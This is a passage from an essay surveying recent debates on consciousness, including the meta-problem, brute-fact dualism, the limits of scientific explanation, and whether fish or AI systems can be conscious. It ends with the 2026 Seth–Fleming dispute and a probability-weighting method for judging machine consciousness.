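Andy Clark and two colleagues offered an answer in 2019, using the same predictive theory of the brain as Seth. Some of the brain's guesses, such as "red" or "pain", come with very high confidence, because an animal that stopped to doubt them would react too late to danger. People are much less sure what causes the red they see, and can wonder whether it comes from a real fruit, a picture or a dream while remaining certain of the red. Since the red seems to stay the same however they change their minds about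 the world, they conclude that it must belong to a separate, private realm.

Fernando and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think this leaves out other people. Humans badly want others to understand how things are for them, but words carry too little information. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each sending some 10 signals a second, or roughly 10 million bits a second in total. Adults read about 238 words a minute, or 4 a second, which at six characters a word and eight bits a character is about 190 bits a second. They describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, but by their own figures it is closer to five, since the optic nerve carries about 50,000 times as much information as reading does. They think we keep trying and failing to say what an experience is like, and so conclude that experience is beyond explanation.

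This is a plausible account of why experiences are hard to put into words, but not obviously of the hard problem, because many ordinary things are also hard to put into words. Nobody could describe every frame of a film in a sentence, for example, but this doesn't lead anyone to conclude that films aren't physical. The two accounts are also difficult to test against each other. If the puzzle depends on public language, people who grow up without one should not be puzzled. Fernando and colleagues cite Oliver Sacks's description of a deaf boy who reached eleven with no language and could not grasp the idea of a question, but someone in that position can't tell us whether anything puzzles him.

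Fernando and colleagues say that judging something to be pink is necessary but not sufficient for experiencing pink, so explaining the judgement doesn't explain the experience. Illusionists disagree, because they deny that anything is left to explain after the judgement. Love (2026), in *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, gives the usual response to illusionism, that there plainly is something more to seeing red, and asks what that conviction is evidence of if not the redness. An illusionist can answer that it is evidence of how the brain represents itself, just as a mirage is evidence of how warm air bends light. But a mirage is an experience of water where there is no water, and critics say that an experience of pain where there is no pain would itself hurt.

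A solution to the meta-problem would still matter to everyone else. It would let neuroscientists explain, without mentioning anything over and above Φ, why we judge that pain is something over and above Φ. That would strengthen Papineau's case against treating the intuition of dualism as evidence.

### Stopping at a brute fact

Some people think that no explanation will be found and that none is needed. In September 2026 *Skeptic* magazine published two articles on whether the hard problem is soluble. Michael Shermer said that it isn't, and Gary Whittenberger said that it is. In *Brain-Dependent Dualism*, a reply to Shermer, Whittenberger (2026) takes up Koch's question of how brain activity can trigger feelings. His answer is "It just does!" He thinks that when enough neurons are wired in a certain way, they produce consciousness. In his view, mental processes are distinct from neural ones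 but depend on them completely, and this could not have been otherwise. He compares it to the existence of the universe, which he also thinks has no explanation.

Chalmers also accepts basic laws without explaining them, but he hopes for a few that would cover every case. Whittenberger makes a claim only about large networks of neurons and doesn't specify the wiring required. Levine thought a brute fact would be strangest at this level. Whittenberger's claim that things could not have been otherwise adds to the difficulty. An identity theorist can say that pain never occurs without Φ because they are the same thing, and Chalmers denies that the two are inseparable in every possible world. Whittenberger holds that they are different things but inseparable, and he gives no reason why they must occur together.

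Whittenberger expects the proof to come from a "brainscope", made of billions of tiny robots that attach to neurons and send a signal whenever one fires. With it, researchers could match experiences to patterns of neural activity far more precisely than they can now. But he and Shermer disagree about what a match means. Shermer equates neural activity with experience, while Whittenberger would say that the activity produces the experience, and the brainscope would give both of them the same readings.

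Love would stop even earlier. He argues that science describes the world in a way any observer could check, while an experience is by definition something for one subject, so no scientific theory can reach it. He suggests replacing "consciousness" with "the Meaning of Life" in a scientific claim to see if it still makes sense. "The Meaning of Life as Integrated Information" does not. This doesn't prove much, since researchers can compare a scan with people's minute-by-minute reports of pain and have nothing similar for the meaning of life. Love accepts that work of this kind is worth doing, but he also asks from whose perspective anyone could confirm a psychophysical law. Researchers can at least check it on themselves in a scanner, and thousands of people can do the same and compare results. This check doesn't work for those who can't tell us what they feel.

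### Animals and machines

Almost everything scientists know about the correlates of consciousness comes from humans who could report their experiences, or from animals whose behaviour researchers interpreted by comparison with ours. In their essay *The Measurement Problem of Consciousness* (2026, first published in 2020), the philosophers Veit and Browning distinguish two difficulties in going beyond this evidence.

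The *indicator validity problem* is that indicators of consciousness found in people may not work for other species. Researchers find these indicators by comparing conscious with unconscious processing, such as when a person sees a picture and when it flashes by too quickly to be seen. Both happen in a conscious being, so an indicator that distinguishes them may fail to distinguish a conscious species from one that has no experience. The *extrapolation problem* concerns artificial systems, which share no ancestry or biology with us to suggest that what indicates consciousness in people also indicates it in them.

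Fish pain illustrates the problem. Some researchers think that consciousness requires loops between the thalamus and the cortex, and others that it requires only local recurrent processing, in which later stages of a sensory system send signals back to earlier ones. Fink points out that fish have no cortex, so they feel nothing on the first hypothesis and may feel pain on the second. Healthy people have both the loops and the local feedback. Human evidence that fits both hypotheses therefore cannot settle whether fish feel pain, unless we add a principle about which features of the human brain matter for consciousness. Levine's alien with its D-valves raises the same problem.

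Researchers have no agreed principle of this kind. Bayne (2026), in *What if ‘consciousness’ isn’t real?*, wrote from a meeting of about 500 consciousness researchers in Santiago that they still disagree about how to tell whether babies, bees or bots are conscious. He wonders whether the concept itself is the problem. A good scientific concept groups things that share an underlying nature, and "consciousness" may not. In that case, there might be no single property to test a bee for. Veit and Browning think we can't wait for certainty and recommend precautions against harming creatures that might be conscious.

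Researchers openly disagree about the principles for judging whether machines are conscious. In 2026 Seth, Block and Tononi argued in *Nature* that AI running on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume by default that it isn't. The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming replied on 1 December in *Unconscious by default?*, a post on his blog, *The Elusive Self*. According to Fleming (2026), they argue that intelligence and consciousness are different things, that there are problems with the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and that several theories make consciousness depend on what a system is made of.

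Seth and Tononi give different reasons for the last point. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, ties consciousness to being a living organism. On Tononi's theory, experience is identical to the cause–effect structure of the physical hardware, so a program that behaves exactly like a person may run on a machine that has almost no experience. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance instead implies that a silicon system would be conscious if it copied a conscious brain's organisation in enough detail.

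Fleming objects mainly to the contrast between intelligence and consciousness. By his account, the *Nature* article counts anything that consists of "doing, or performing functions" as intelligence. Anything psychologists measure in a machine would then be a sign of intelligence, and no experiment could provide evidence that the machine is conscious. Yet psychologists have learned about human consciousness by studying functions, such as making information widely available in the brain and monitoring one's own mental states. Researchers can investigate whether those functions depend on biology, and Fleming finds it arbitrary to suppose that consciousness depends on it while planning and imagination don't.

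Fleming also argues against his opponents from the history of how life came to be explained. He suspects that the idea of a consciousness separate from everything a system does will be abandoned, as the vital force was. Seth uses the same history but reaches a different view of machines, because he thinks metabolism and the regulation of a body are part of what explains experience. Chalmers's objection to the comparison with life applies to both, but it does not answer Fleming's complaint about method. If no behaviour or mechanism could show that a machine is conscious, then by the same standard we would have no evidence about whether fish are conscious.

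Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, try to take the disagreement into account. They set the hard problem aside and take up a "mapping problem", which assumes that experience depends on how a system is organised and asks which level of description matters. The levels are behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the living organism, and the organism together with its environment. They weight these levels by plausibility and combine the weights with evidence about a particular system. Suppose someone gives 40 per cent to computation and 60 per cent to the living organism, and thinks a certain machine has a 50 per cent chance of being conscious if computation matters and none if life does. The overall probability is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 per cent. With the weights reversed, it is 30 per cent.

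Love calls a similar proposal by other researchers a surrender, because adding up theories that nobody can check doesn't make any of them easier to check. The method does at least show where the number comes from, which in this example is largely the weights. Further scans of human volunteers would do little to change those weights, because every volunteer both computes and is alive.
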